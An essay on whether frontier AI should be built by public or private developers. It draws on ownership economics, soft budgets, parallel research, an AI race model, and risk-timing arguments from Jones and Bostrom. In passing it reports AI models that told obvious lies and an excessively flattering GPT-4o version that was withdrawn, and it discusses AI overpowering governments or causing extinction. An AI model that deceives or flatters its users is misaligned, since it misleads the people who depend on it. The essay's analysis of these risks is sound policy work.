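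Frontier AI resembles weapons design because buyers can test many of a model's abilities and invention matters a lot. It also resembles armed forces, because whoever controls a model capable of serious cyberattacks has a weapon. Governments usually let private firms design weapons but keep the finished weapons in public hands, and MacAskill's treaty divides the work in the same way.

The model also omits the fact that most AI users buy it for themselves. Hart and colleagues find that private firms reach the ideal if customers can judge quality and suppliers compete at every level of it, because any loss of quality lowers the price a firm can charge. They think this works well for schools and less well for hospitals, where patients often can't tell whether a hospital has saved money by giving them worse care. A programmer can see whether an AI's code runs, but can't see whether the developer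 skipped testing it for help with making biological weapons, and would probably not be the person harmed. Competition should therefore maintain everyday quality well but limit the risk of disasters poorly.

A government could also take only some of an owner's rights. For example, it could require a private developer to get official approval before cutting safety work but leave all other decisions to the developer. Hart and colleagues don't work out this case, but their equations cover it. If the two sides split the gains equally, society gets 3.2 when cutting is very harmful and 4.7 when it isn't. Compared with ordinary private ownership, that is much better in the first case and only slightly worse in the second. On these numbers, a veto over safety cuts does better than a public laboratory with λ = ½ in both cases.

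But officials can't veto cuts they don't know about. The immigration service had staff at the New Jersey centre, but ESMOR told its guards not to share information with them and encouraged the service to reassign an officer who had complained. The service also did not do all it could to enforce the contract. An AI regulator would need inspectors with access to the developer's records and staff, and superiors who acted on what the inspectors found.

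Politicians' own interests can distort the choice between public and private ownership in either direction. Hart and colleagues show that a corrupt politician will privatise too much, since a private owner can afford a larger bribe than a public manager who might be replaced. A politician who wants to hand out jobs will privatise too little. In AI, this second danger, too little privatisation, is greater in projects with many member states, each of which wants a data centre.

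### Soft budgets

Public laboratories are also harder to close. The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that socialist governments kept rescuing state firms that lost money, and that managers came to expect it. He called this a soft budget constraint, as opposed to a hard one, under which a firm has to cover its costs or shut.

Even a sensible government can end up rescuing a project that overruns its budget. Suppose a public laboratory promises a model worth $12 billion for $10 billion, spends the $10 billion, and then asks for another $8 billion to finish. The first $10 billion is already gone, so it makes sense to spend $8 billion more for something worth $12 billion, even though the public will have paid $18 billion in total. A manager who expects this has little reason to give an honest estimate at the start. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*,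 compare this with other commitment problems, in which a promise that was sensible to make stops being sensible to keep. The plan by Tan and colleagues to shut their Airbus for AI if it misses its milestones has this weakness, because by the time it missed one, several governments would have jobs and reputations at stake.

Private companies can have soft budgets too. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls a taxpayer rescue of the AI industry increasingly likely, and argues that a rescue should mean nationalisation. If investors expect a rescue, they will lend too freely to companies that are spending too much, and the public will carry the risk without owning anything. A credible threat to wipe out shareholders in any rescue would make investors more careful. Once the government owned the laboratories, though, it would have to hold them to their budgets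 itself.

A soft budget can help safety. A laboratory that can't go bankrupt can afford a pause like OpenAI's in September, though it can also afford to waste money. To allow pauses without encouraging waste, a government could set aside money for safety pauses and keep a firm limit on all other spending.

### One large project or several attempts

A single public project could pool compute and avoid paying for the same research several times. But the economist Richard Nelson argued that duplication is often worth the money when nobody knows which approach will work. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells the example Nelson gave in a 1961 article.

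An air force wants a new fighter plane. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 per cent chance of being a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A bad design needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. With two built at once, it is $88 million and 50.8 months, so the second prototype more than pays for itself. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the best number of prototypes is three.

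Scherer objects that Nelson left out a cheaper method, which is to build one prototype, test it, and start another only if the first disappoints. With up to three attempts, this costs $80.4 million but takes 65.7 months. It beats building the two prototypes simultaneously only if a month of delay costs less than about $510,000. If Amodei is right about what AI could do for medicine, each month saved is worth a great deal, which favors parallel work. But if a slower pace would make AI safer, some of the delay that Nelson counts as a cost is a benefit.

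Parallel attempts can also produce a better result. Suppose the quality of finished models follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The best of three independent attempts should then beat a single one by an average of 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely attempts vary), according to CBU statistics Wiki's *Quick formula for the expected value of a Normal order statistic*. A University of Washington table gives 1.16 for the best of five. If attempts average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the best of three should score about 108.5 on average and the best of five about 111.6.

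Those figures assume that each laboratory has as much compute as a single project would. If three laboratories instead split that compute equally, one pooled project would on average produce a better model than the best of the three whenever tripling the compute raises the expected score by more than 0.85 standard deviations. With five laboratories, five times the compute would have to raise it by more than 1.16 standard deviations.

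The attempts also have to be independent. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that many ways to approach a scientific problem are publicly known, so different teams may well choose the same ones. Frontier developers use similar methods, buy similar chips and hire each other's staff. If three-quarters of the variation in their results came from causes they all share, the advantage of several attempts would halve, to 0.42 standard deviations for three and 0.58 for five. Tandon (1983), in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, accepts that some duplication is worthwhile under uncertainty but shows that competing firms may do too much of it. A firm that wins a race counts the whole prize as a gain, even if a rival would have finished a week later.

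More competitors tend to produce a better leading model but also a more dangerous worst one. Users can choose the best model, but the most careless developer puts everyone at risk. If developers' care varies in the same bell-shaped way, the most careless of five should be 1.16 standard deviations below average.

A single owner can try several approaches to a problem at once, as the American government did when it built the atomic bomb. It backed five ways of making the nuclear material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. Scherer notes that experts' rankings of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so an early choice of one could easily have been wrong. In peacetime, a finance ministry will see four teams working on one problem and want to cancel three. The long terms for programme directors in the CERN for AI plan would give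 some protection against this.

In an earlier memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) found parallel work most attractive when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. This suggests a compromise for AI in which many independent teams could try ideas on small models, while a public body could pool compute for the few very large training runs. The compromise would work only if results from small models were a good guide to results from large ones.

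### The case for public provision

Economists usually give three reasons for a government to step in, and each has been applied to AI.

A natural monopoly exists when one supplier can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. Water pipes are the standard example. Frontier AI resembles a natural monopoly in its training costs, because training a model costs a huge amount and the developer can then spread that cost over any number of users. If three companies each spend $10 billion on nearly identical models, they have spent $20 billion more than one would have. The resemblance is weaker for running the models, which also takes a lot of compute and costs more as use grows.

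So far the market for models doesn't look like a monopoly. The leading developers compete with each other and with free models. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen steeply since 2022. Some of that fall comes from better chips and methods, and some may come from investors subsidising customers for now. A natural monopoly can go through a price war before the losers leave and the winner raises its prices. If several developers can survive once they have to cover their full costs, that would be strong evidence that the market is not a natural monopoly.

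Cloud computing is more concentrated. According to an opinion article in The Jordan Times, it is the main bottleneck in AI development, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft control 67 per cent of the market. Three large firms may have enough power to overcharge or to favour their own models, even though they are not a natural monopoly. Public data centres or utility-style price rules would address this directly, without requiring the government to build a frontier model.

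Another reason is that knowledge isn't used up when it is shared. If one laboratory discovers a cheaper way to train models, the discovery can help every other laboratory, so the discoverer collects only part of its value. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, Nelson argued in 1959 that firms therefore do less research than society needs. He later rejected this whole approach, calling it a "disastrous way to think about the role of the state".

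Companies spend so much on AI that the world probably does enough AI research in total, but it may well do too little of the kinds that benefit everyone, such as work on how models reason and when they fail. Companies may be spending too much on catching up with each other and too little on knowledge they would have to share. A public laboratory could fill the gap, but so could grants to universities, which cost less and need no change of ownership.

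The last reason is that some of the harm from AI falls on people who neither made the model nor bought it. A developer that doesn't pay for this harm will take too many risks. The standard remedies are taxes, safety rules and the right to sue. Lawsuits work badly for the largest risks, since no company can pay damages greater than everything it owns, and a catastrophe might leave no one to sue. Rules work badly when officials can't say in advance what careful work looks like. The case for direct public control becomes strong where both fail, as they might for the most dangerous models.

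In September 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, used this kind of reasoning to propose that the US government build its own AI, from chips to applications, alongside private industry. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024), who works on AI infrastructure, complained that papers like this often describe the industry as it was six months earlier. He wrote that six months is a very short time for a government but a very long time in AI. He was criticizing the writers' knowledge, but his complaint also applies to a public developer whose plans need a legislature's approval.

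### Baig and Annett against Khanna

In May 2026 the economists Taimur Baig, of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued in The Business Times for nationalising parts of the AI industry. Khanna's *Who should own AI?* (2026) answered them in The Straits Times in July.

According to Khanna, Baig and Annett first argue that AI is a safety risk because criminals could use it to attack power grids or design a deadly pathogen. States control nuclear technology because it can be used for both energy and weapons, and Baig and Annett think AI may deserve similar treatment. They also worry that a handful of companies will turn economic power into political power. Finally, like the Public AI Network, they note that AI draws on public research and data. They conclude that the public should get a share of the profits, much as a sovereign wealth fund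 pays out its returns. In DBS's podcast episode about the article, *AI and National Interest with Dr. Anthony Annett*, Baig asks whether AI should be nationalised "or at least" have much of its equity in public hands.

Khanna replies that a state can secure a reactor but not code that is already on millions of laptops. He also expects nationalised laboratories to be slower and less capable, because bureaucracies reward caution rather than experiment. He would treat each layer of the industry separately, with export controls and testing standards for chips and data centres. He sees no sense in nationalising the thousands of small companies that build applications. He accepts that the safety argument has some force for the most powerful models, and says that nationalising their developers might make AI safer.

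Khanna is right about the applications and about models that anyone can already download. His point about laptops is much weaker for the next frontier model, which will need an enormous data centre that inspectors can find. He gives no evidence that public laboratories would be less capable, although statistical studies of ownership offer some. Even if he is correct, Hart and colleagues would expect a public developer to be "safer but slower" when safety cuts do a lot of harm, and in that case the public developer is the better choice. Baig and Annett's fairness argument doesn't favour nationalisation over a tax or a non-voting stake, which would also give the public a share of the profits.

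### Facts that would settle the question

The most important unknown is how much harm a developer does for each dollar or week it saves on safety. In the worked example, the better choice between public and private ownership changes when the harm reaches 63 cents per dollar saved. Nobody has a comparable figure for a real AI company. Records of near misses would help, especially if they showed whether problems became more common after a laboratory shortened its tests. The companies hold most of these records, so a government could learn a lot by requiring them to report incidents in a standard form.

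It would also help to know how well tests predict a model's behaviour after release. If they predict it well, a government can write the tests into licences and buy AI the way it buys weapons, from private designers who must meet a specification. If models regularly pass their tests and then do something dangerous, written rules will miss too much, and a public body will need either a veto over the developer's decisions or ownership of the most dangerous models.

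The choice between one project and several depends on how much results vary between laboratories with similar compute, and on how much better a model gets when its compute triples. Developers probably know the effect of tripling compute fairly well from their own experiments. The variation between laboratories is harder to measure because there are so few frontier laboratories.

Other conditions depend on policy. Governments can decide what to pay public researchers, whether to let them act without asking a ministry, and whether to fund rival teams. On the table's numbers, how a government runs its laboratory matters about as much as whether it owns one. A public laboratory with good pay and real independence would be near λ = 1, where it does much better than the private owner if cutting is very harmful and only 0.3 worse if it isn't.

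## Models of competition: would one public project be slower, and would that be worse?

Khanna objects that nationalised laboratories would be slower, predicting that public managers would take longer than private ones to reach the same level of AI. The objection also depends on a value judgement that the delay would do more harm than good. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could accept the prediction and count the delay in the project's favour.

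The prediction that a public project would be slower matters most if the project replaces private laboratories, because everyone would then have to wait for its advances. If it competes with them and falls behind, taxpayers lose money and its users get a weaker product, but the frontier advances at roughly the same speed as before.

### Pooled compute against bureaucracy

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider whether development would be slower if the US government merged the Western AGI projects into one, or closed all but the leader. They expect that pooled compute would speed the project up, while more bureaucracy and fewer independent ideas would slow it down. They don't know which effect would be larger, and they call their work a rough research note.

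Merging the companies' chips would probably give a public project a single boost, while bureaucracy would slow it every year. Suppose four equal companies each double their compute annually. A merger gives one project four times as much compute as any of them had, which is equal to two years' growth. If the project then advances 20 per cent more slowly than the companies would have, its lead over where they would have been lasts ten years. If it advances at half their speed, the lead lasts four years.

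Those figures overstate the benefit of merging, because progress also comes from better methods, many of the chips are busy serving customers, and merging four companies would itself take time. Even so, one project could plausibly reach a goal two years away sooner than separate companies would, but take longer to reach a goal ten years away.

A merger also leaves the field with one management team. A laboratory's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and which experiments to drop. As with parallel research, the best of several teams is likely to make these decisions better than a single team would.

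Some readers of *Should there be just one western AGI project* expected a much larger slowdown than the note predicts. One wrote in the online discussion that a merger would probably slow progress "massively". Another asked whether central control had slowed the Manhattan Project. The first reader replied that hardly anyone in the West had been working on an atomic bomb before then, so there was nothing to merge. He thought nuclear fusion was a better example, because many teams were learning quickly in the 1960s until governments put most of the money into one design, the tokamak, and progress became very slow.

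A third reader thought that fusion had been too hard before modern magnets and electronics, and that this difficulty had caused the centralisation. Someone else objected that, by his rough count, about half of today's private fusion companies use other designs, some dating from the 1960s. This settles little, because nobody knows whether the neglected designs would have worked. But it does show that a single project can go wrong even without lazy officials, if one faction wins the budget and everyone else's ideas go untested.

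Davidson conceded in the discussion that a slowdown could be an argument for a merger, because it would give researchers more time to solve alignment. But he didn't want bureaucracy that makes everyone slower and less competent, since reducing the risks from AI also requires competent people.

### China's response

A faster American project could make the race less intense. If the United States is far ahead, it can stop for safety work near the end without losing its lead. Whether it can do this depends on how many months ahead it is, which depends on what China does.

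Suppose American companies would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30, giving the US a lead of six months. If a merger cuts the American time by a quarter and China does nothing, the lead doubles to twelve months. If China also merges its projects and cuts its time by a quarter, the lead shrinks to four and a half months, because a quarter of 30 is more than a quarter of 24. If bureaucracy cancels the American gain while China still speeds up, China finishes six weeks before the US.

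Davidson and Hadshar think China would probably speed up and might also try to hold the US back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes many of the chips. It might also be politically hard to stop a project that Congress had funded to beat China, at the time when stopping mattered most. So their best guess is that a merger would make the race between the two countries worse. They could be wrong if China can't get enough chips to respond, or if the American merger goes unusually well. These are all informed guesses about how two governments would behave.

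### Whether one project would be easier to protect

Theft can quickly eliminate a lead, because a thief who copies a model's parameters doesn't need to repeat the training. It could also give a criminal group a dangerous model that the group could not have built itself.

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and it would probably have the government's best protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, and foreign spies might start attacking it earlier, before its defences were ready. It might also employ more people than the separate laboratories did, which would give spies more people to recruit. In an example from the online discussion, a government merges three laboratories with 100 employees each and then expands the merged project to 1,000.

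A commenter used invented numbers to show why several projects could still be worse than one. If a spy has a 50 per cent chance of stealing from a single project and a 33 per cent chance of stealing from each of three separate ones, the chance of at least one theft from the three is about 70 per cent. This assumes that the three attempts are independent. If all three companies use the same flawed software, the true figure could be much closer to 33 per cent.

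Davidson and Hadshar expect that the government could protect several companies well enough, either by supplying the security itself or by requiring it, though they admit they aren't experts on this. They argue that better security should stop most criminals and smaller states, but that China has the skill to get through stronger defences and would have more reason to try. So a merger is more likely to keep dangerous models away from terrorists than to preserve the American lead.

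### A model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out mathematically how competition could lead developers to neglect safety. Their model has these parts:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
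- That AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

μ measures how much capability matters relative to cutting corners. If μ is 1, the worst possible team could match the best by taking no precautions. If μ is 5, cutting corners gains a team comparatively little.

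Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the benefit is se/μ for each unit of safety it gives up. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if it would have won anyway, which is 1/n. Teams go on cutting until the two are equal:

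s = μ/(en)

The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ ≥ en. With μ = 1 and e = 1, it is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
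|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1, two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 1, five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5, two teams | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5, five teams | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1, two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 1, five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Fewer teams and less enmity both make the race safer. Surprisingly, more information can make it more dangerous. When every team can see every team's capability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows (its lead divided by the level of enmity), so a close race is very dangerous. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't tell that the race is close, so they don't take less care in response.

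Adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, the least capable teams take the biggest risks, and such a team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

The formulas also apply to mergers. Suppose there are five American companies and one Chinese one, with μ = 1 and nobody knowing any project's capabilities. Merging the American companies leaves two projects. If enmity stays at 1, the risk falls from 83 per cent to 50. But two governments might hate losing to each other much more than six companies do. If enmity is one-third among the six companies and rises to 1 between the two projects, the risk is 50 per cent both before and after the merger. If enmity starts at one-fifth instead, the merger raises the risk from 17 per cent to 50. A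 merger that turned a commercial race into a military one could therefore be a mistake even though it removed four competitors.

### What the race model leaves out

The model assumes that the only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down in the race. A worldwide monopoly would have no rivals and would therefore choose complete safety, but real monopolies have accidents. Nobody has measured μ or e for the AI industry, so the model's percentages are not forecasts.

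The model also omits any reward for being careful. Customers may prefer a safer product, and companies may look for faults in each other's systems or publish safety research to appear responsible. Davidson and Hadshar call this a race to the top. Such a reward is fairly easy to add to the model. Suppose there are two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, and customers pay each team for its precautions, win or lose, so that a completely careful team earns a fifth of the value of winning. The safety level then rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 30 per cent. A regulator could achieve the same effect by fining careless teams the same amount. Participants in the online discussion *AI arms race* suggested extending the model in both these ways.

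Customers may not play this part well. One commenter on the Forethought note had doubted from the start that many customers would choose a model because it was safer. His doubts grew after several companies released models that told obvious lies and people, including him, used them anyway because they were more capable. He did think OpenAI's withdrawal of an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o might make companies look responsive to complaints. Users could see the faults in both cases, but competition gives much weaker protection against hidden faults, as with Hart and colleagues' hospitals.

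The same commenter argued that each new AGI adds a risk of disaster, even without a race. If each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a disastrous system, five projects have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one. One of the note's authors replied that a single good laboratory could also save the others from disaster by solving alignment or proving that the usual training methods are dangerous, and that closing four of today's five leading laboratories at random would make such a discovery less likely. He thought this benefit outweighed the added risk for now, but that the balance could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. He later wrote that two projects are probably better than either one or six.

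That seems a sensible reading of the arguments, though it is a judgement, not a result of the model. Two projects keep some rivalry and some variety in research, with far fewer chances for a careless developer to get ahead. Davidson and Hadshar also prefer several projects to one, mainly because of the power a single project would have.

### What a delay costs

If AI would do a great deal of good, people will suffer while they wait for it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to cure most diseases and reverse ageing. If he is right, a year's delay could mean tens of millions more deaths, though fewer than 62 million, since doctors would need time to test new treatments and get them to everyone.

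A delay would also reduce incomes. If AI raised economic growth from 2 per cent a year to 10, a project that started this faster growth a year late would leave people almost 8 per cent poorer at every later date until growth slowed. The old, the sick and the poor would lose most, because they have less time to wait and, given their present lives, less to lose by taking a risk.

These costs have to be weighed against the risk that AI kills everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much of that risk would be worth taking. He starts from the value Americans place on a year of their own lives, which is about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Suppose that running advanced AI for one more year raises consumption by 10 per cent and has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The expected loss is 1 per cent of six years' consumption,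 or 6 per cent of a year's. That is less than the 10 per cent gain, so it is worth running the AI. If the chance of extinction is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 12 per cent and it is better not to run it.

As people get richer, another year of life becomes worth more to them than another purchase, so at some point they should stop running the AI. The stopping point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which Jones measures with γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of income improves life by the same amount. At γ = 2 or more, there is a limit to how good money can make life. With a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction and γ = 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if they survive. At γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent.

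In a second model, society takes the whole risk once, at the start. The highest risk worth taking is then:

| | Growth rises to 10% a year | Growth rises and the death rate halves | Unlimited wealth at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies taking only a small risk, but longer lives justify taking a much bigger one. Extra money soon stops mattering very much, while an extra year of life is the same kind of thing as the years people are putting at risk.

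Jones says that he made up the 1 and 2 per cent risks, and he leaves out safety research that might make waiting worthwhile. He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction would be much worse, because it would also prevent all future generations. In his model, giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. At γ = 2, it lowers the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth from 7 per cent to 3. If AI also halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30 per cent to 91, because future people would live longer too and there would be more of them.

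### How much safety a year must buy

In his simplest calculation, Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. On these assumptions, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

A public project would delay frontier AI, not ban it permanently, so the useful question is how much safer the project would have to be to justify the delay. The table gives answers for a one-year delay, using Jones's equations for γ = 2 with faster growth and half the death rate, and Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years.

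| Risk of launching now | Waiting is worthwhile if the risk falls below: Jones | Waiting is worthwhile if the risk falls below: Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.7% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 7.8% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 0.4% | Never worthwhile |

If private companies would launch with a 10 per cent risk, a public project that took a year longer would need to reduce that risk by only half a percentage point on Jones's assumptions, or by a little over two points on Bostrom's, to justify the delay. These reductions are small compared with the differences in the race model. But on Bostrom's assumptions, even a perfectly safe public project isn't worth a year's wait if the private risk is below about 2.4 per cent. On Jones's, the threshold is about 0.6 per cent. People may disagree about whether a slower public project would be worse because they disagree about how dangerous the private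 ones are.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also calculates the best delay when safety improves with time. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its level each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is over nine years, and at 5 per cent the best choice is to launch at once. Waiting is most useful when safety research progresses at a moderate speed, because very fast research soon removes most of the risk and very slow research achieves little.

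His most relevant result for public projects is that, in many of his scenarios, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. This is because he expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. Bureaucracy would instead slow the early work without guaranteeing a pause at the end. A monopoly like the one in MacAskill's treaty could make that pause easier, if its members still wanted it.

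Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early, and people might then refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories. Chips could keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance suddenly when the pause ended.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A reader discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online complained that its calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and that people would quote it anyway as a reason to hurry. Bostrom replied that he wasn't defending it as the correct view overall. He had counted only the interests of people alive today, as one part of a larger moral question. Leaving out future generations is a large omission, because extinction would prevent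 them from existing, while a year's delay would affect them very little.

It also matters who decides how much risk to take. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that humanity might reasonably accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who want to live longer should accept more. Both an elderly company founder and an elderly president may therefore have good personal reasons to hurry.

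### What private developers did in 2026

In the race model with full information, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a rule that looks rather similar. Its original safety policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the new version, it would no longer delay dangerous work if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, The Edge Singapore reported.

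Anthropic's explanation was also close to the model. It wrote that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Someone who had pushed for the new policy noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, so the promise was weaker than many people had thought.

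This is good evidence that competition can weaken a company's commitment to safety, and Anthropic had emphasized its commitment more than most. It is not conclusive, because a company that wants to move faster to make more money can always blame its rivals.

OpenAI's pause in September, which lost it ground, is evidence on the other side. In the race model, a team would accept that loss only if the danger to itself were greater. OpenAI may have thought it was, or feared lawsuits and regulators, or cared more about the danger than the model assumes. But one pause doesn't show that a company would stop for a year, or stop when a rival was about to overtake it.

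OpenAI's November proposal for industry-wide limits makes sense for a company in that position, since a common limit would let it be careful without falling behind. Such a limit could also suit a company that was already ahead, because it can preserve that lead.

Companies could be held to a common limit without a merger or public ownership. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that they could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. That would address Anthropic's complaint about careless rivals, at least within one country. They also describe a compromise in which a single project does only the initial training and the safety tests, then shares models close to the frontier with many companies, which adapt and sell them. This would avoid some duplicated spending and preserve competition for customers. One organisation would still decide whether to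 train the next model, and a government worried about China could press it to hurry.

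## Political theory: who should decide, and where power would gather

A central body that approved training runs would decide how much risk everyone else bears, as would a public laboratory or a company with no close rival. Supporters of public AI think only democratic control could give anyone the right to make such decisions. Some critics reply that democracy is the wrong way to make most decisions about AI, and others fear that a government with its own frontier AI could end democracy.

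### Three arguments for democratic control

One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* is a manifesto for giving the public power over AI's rules, goals, profits and ownership. It combines three arguments that most supporters of democratic control use in some form:

- Affected interests: People should have a say in decisions that affect them. Frontier developers make decisions that affect almost everyone. So almost everyone should have a say in those decisions.
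- Domination: Nobody should live under a power they cannot contest. An organisation with far better AI than anyone else would have that kind of power. So the people living under it need a way to contest what it does.
- Common inheritance: People who help to make something valuable deserve a share of it. AI draws on public research and on the writing, art and code of millions of people. So the public deserves a share of AI.

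The premise about affected interests is too broad as stated. Someone who turns down a marriage proposal affects the other person a great deal, but doesn't owe them a vote. Many philosophers prefer a narrower rule, under which people deserve a vote only on decisions that somebody can force them to obey. That rule would entitle people to vote on a chatbot's design if they must use it to collect a state benefit, but not if they use it by choice.

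The risk of an AI catastrophe doesn't fit neatly under either rule. Nobody orders the public to do anything, but people can't opt out of the danger, so it is more like force than a purchase. The argument is therefore strong for decisions about catastrophic risk and weak for decisions about a chatbot's price or tone. It also doesn't settle how much of a say people should get, since a right to be heard by a regulator and a vote on the board would both count.

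The argument about domination has a long history, and its best-known modern version comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time. Similarly, an AI company's good intentions don't make it safe to depend on that company completely. But a state laboratory that nobody can inspect, sue or vote out would dominate people too. Public ownership helps only if it gives people more ways to contest decisions than they had before. It may give foreigners fewer, since they can sometimes change suppliers but can't vote in another country's elections.

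The common-inheritance argument is the weakest of the three as a case for control. Every novelist draws on common knowledge, and few people think the public therefore owns the novel. AI developers, by contrast, copied particular works, often without asking, and now sell products that compete with the people who made them. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Democratising AI* that developers could pay for licensed collections of training data, but note that this doesn't settle how to pay people whose work keeps earning money after training. A tax could pay everyone else, but neither licensing nor a tax would give anyone a vote. The work also came from all over the world, so a fund that paid only Americans would leave out most contributors.

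One Project wants public ownership as well as rules because it thinks companies eventually capture their regulators. Its example is American radio. In the 1920s Congress declared the airwaves public property and made broadcasters "public trustees", but over several decades industry lobbying removed every meaningful obligation. As One Project tells it, this is also a warning about public ownership, because the public owned the airwaves throughout. One Project responds that the public needs governing power as well as legal title. But industry lobbyists would then have a reason to target whoever exercised that power.

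### Himmelreich's objections

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2022) raises five objections to the idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI.

The most basic argument is that AI doesn't need democratic legitimacy. States need it because they coerce people, affect almost every part of life and organise cooperation across a whole society. In Himmelreich's view, AI does none of these things on its own. It can become part of a tax system or police force that does them, but then voters should control the tax system or the police.

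He published this objection in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, and it has become less convincing as AI has become more capable. A developer that could one day overpower governments would meet all three of his conditions. The objection is still strong against votes on ordinary software.

He also thinks wider participation would duplicate existing institutions, because legislatures, courts and agencies can already set broad standards, and developers can make detailed choices such as which data to use. But the details are often political. For example, a town council may decide that neighbours should share their solar power fairly, but whoever writes the software decides whose electric car charges first. The authority of existing institutions also stops at national borders. Seger and colleagues add that these institutions can get stuck in old political quarrels.

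Another objection is that participation takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustice. For example, if meetings are long and unpaid, people with money and free time will have the most influence. Organisers can reduce this problem by choosing participants by lottery and paying them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that democratic processes in several critical areas would cost companies much less than the alternatives, such as a forced break-up or a loss of public trust. That may be true of a company that would otherwise face a break-up, but most companies don't expect one.

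Himmelreich calls participation "morally myopic" because the public has blind spots and can create moral problems of its own. Voters in one country, for example, may care too little about foreigners or future generations. Company boards and ministers have blind spots too, so the objection counts against democracy only if the alternative has fewer, as is sometimes true of courts and constitutional rights.

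Finally, he argues that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to demand it. Suppose an algorithm wrongly rates a defendant as likely to reoffend. She needs a right of appeal and a judge who can overturn the rating. A vote would do little for her, especially if most voters don't mind the error. This is his best objection, although somebody still has to pass the law that gives her that right.

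Himmelreich wants to improve the democratic quality of the officials and agencies that carry out collective decisions, not to free AI from democratic control. This aim is hard to reconcile with One Project's citizens' assemblies, but a national laboratory closely supervised by an elected legislature might fit it quite well.

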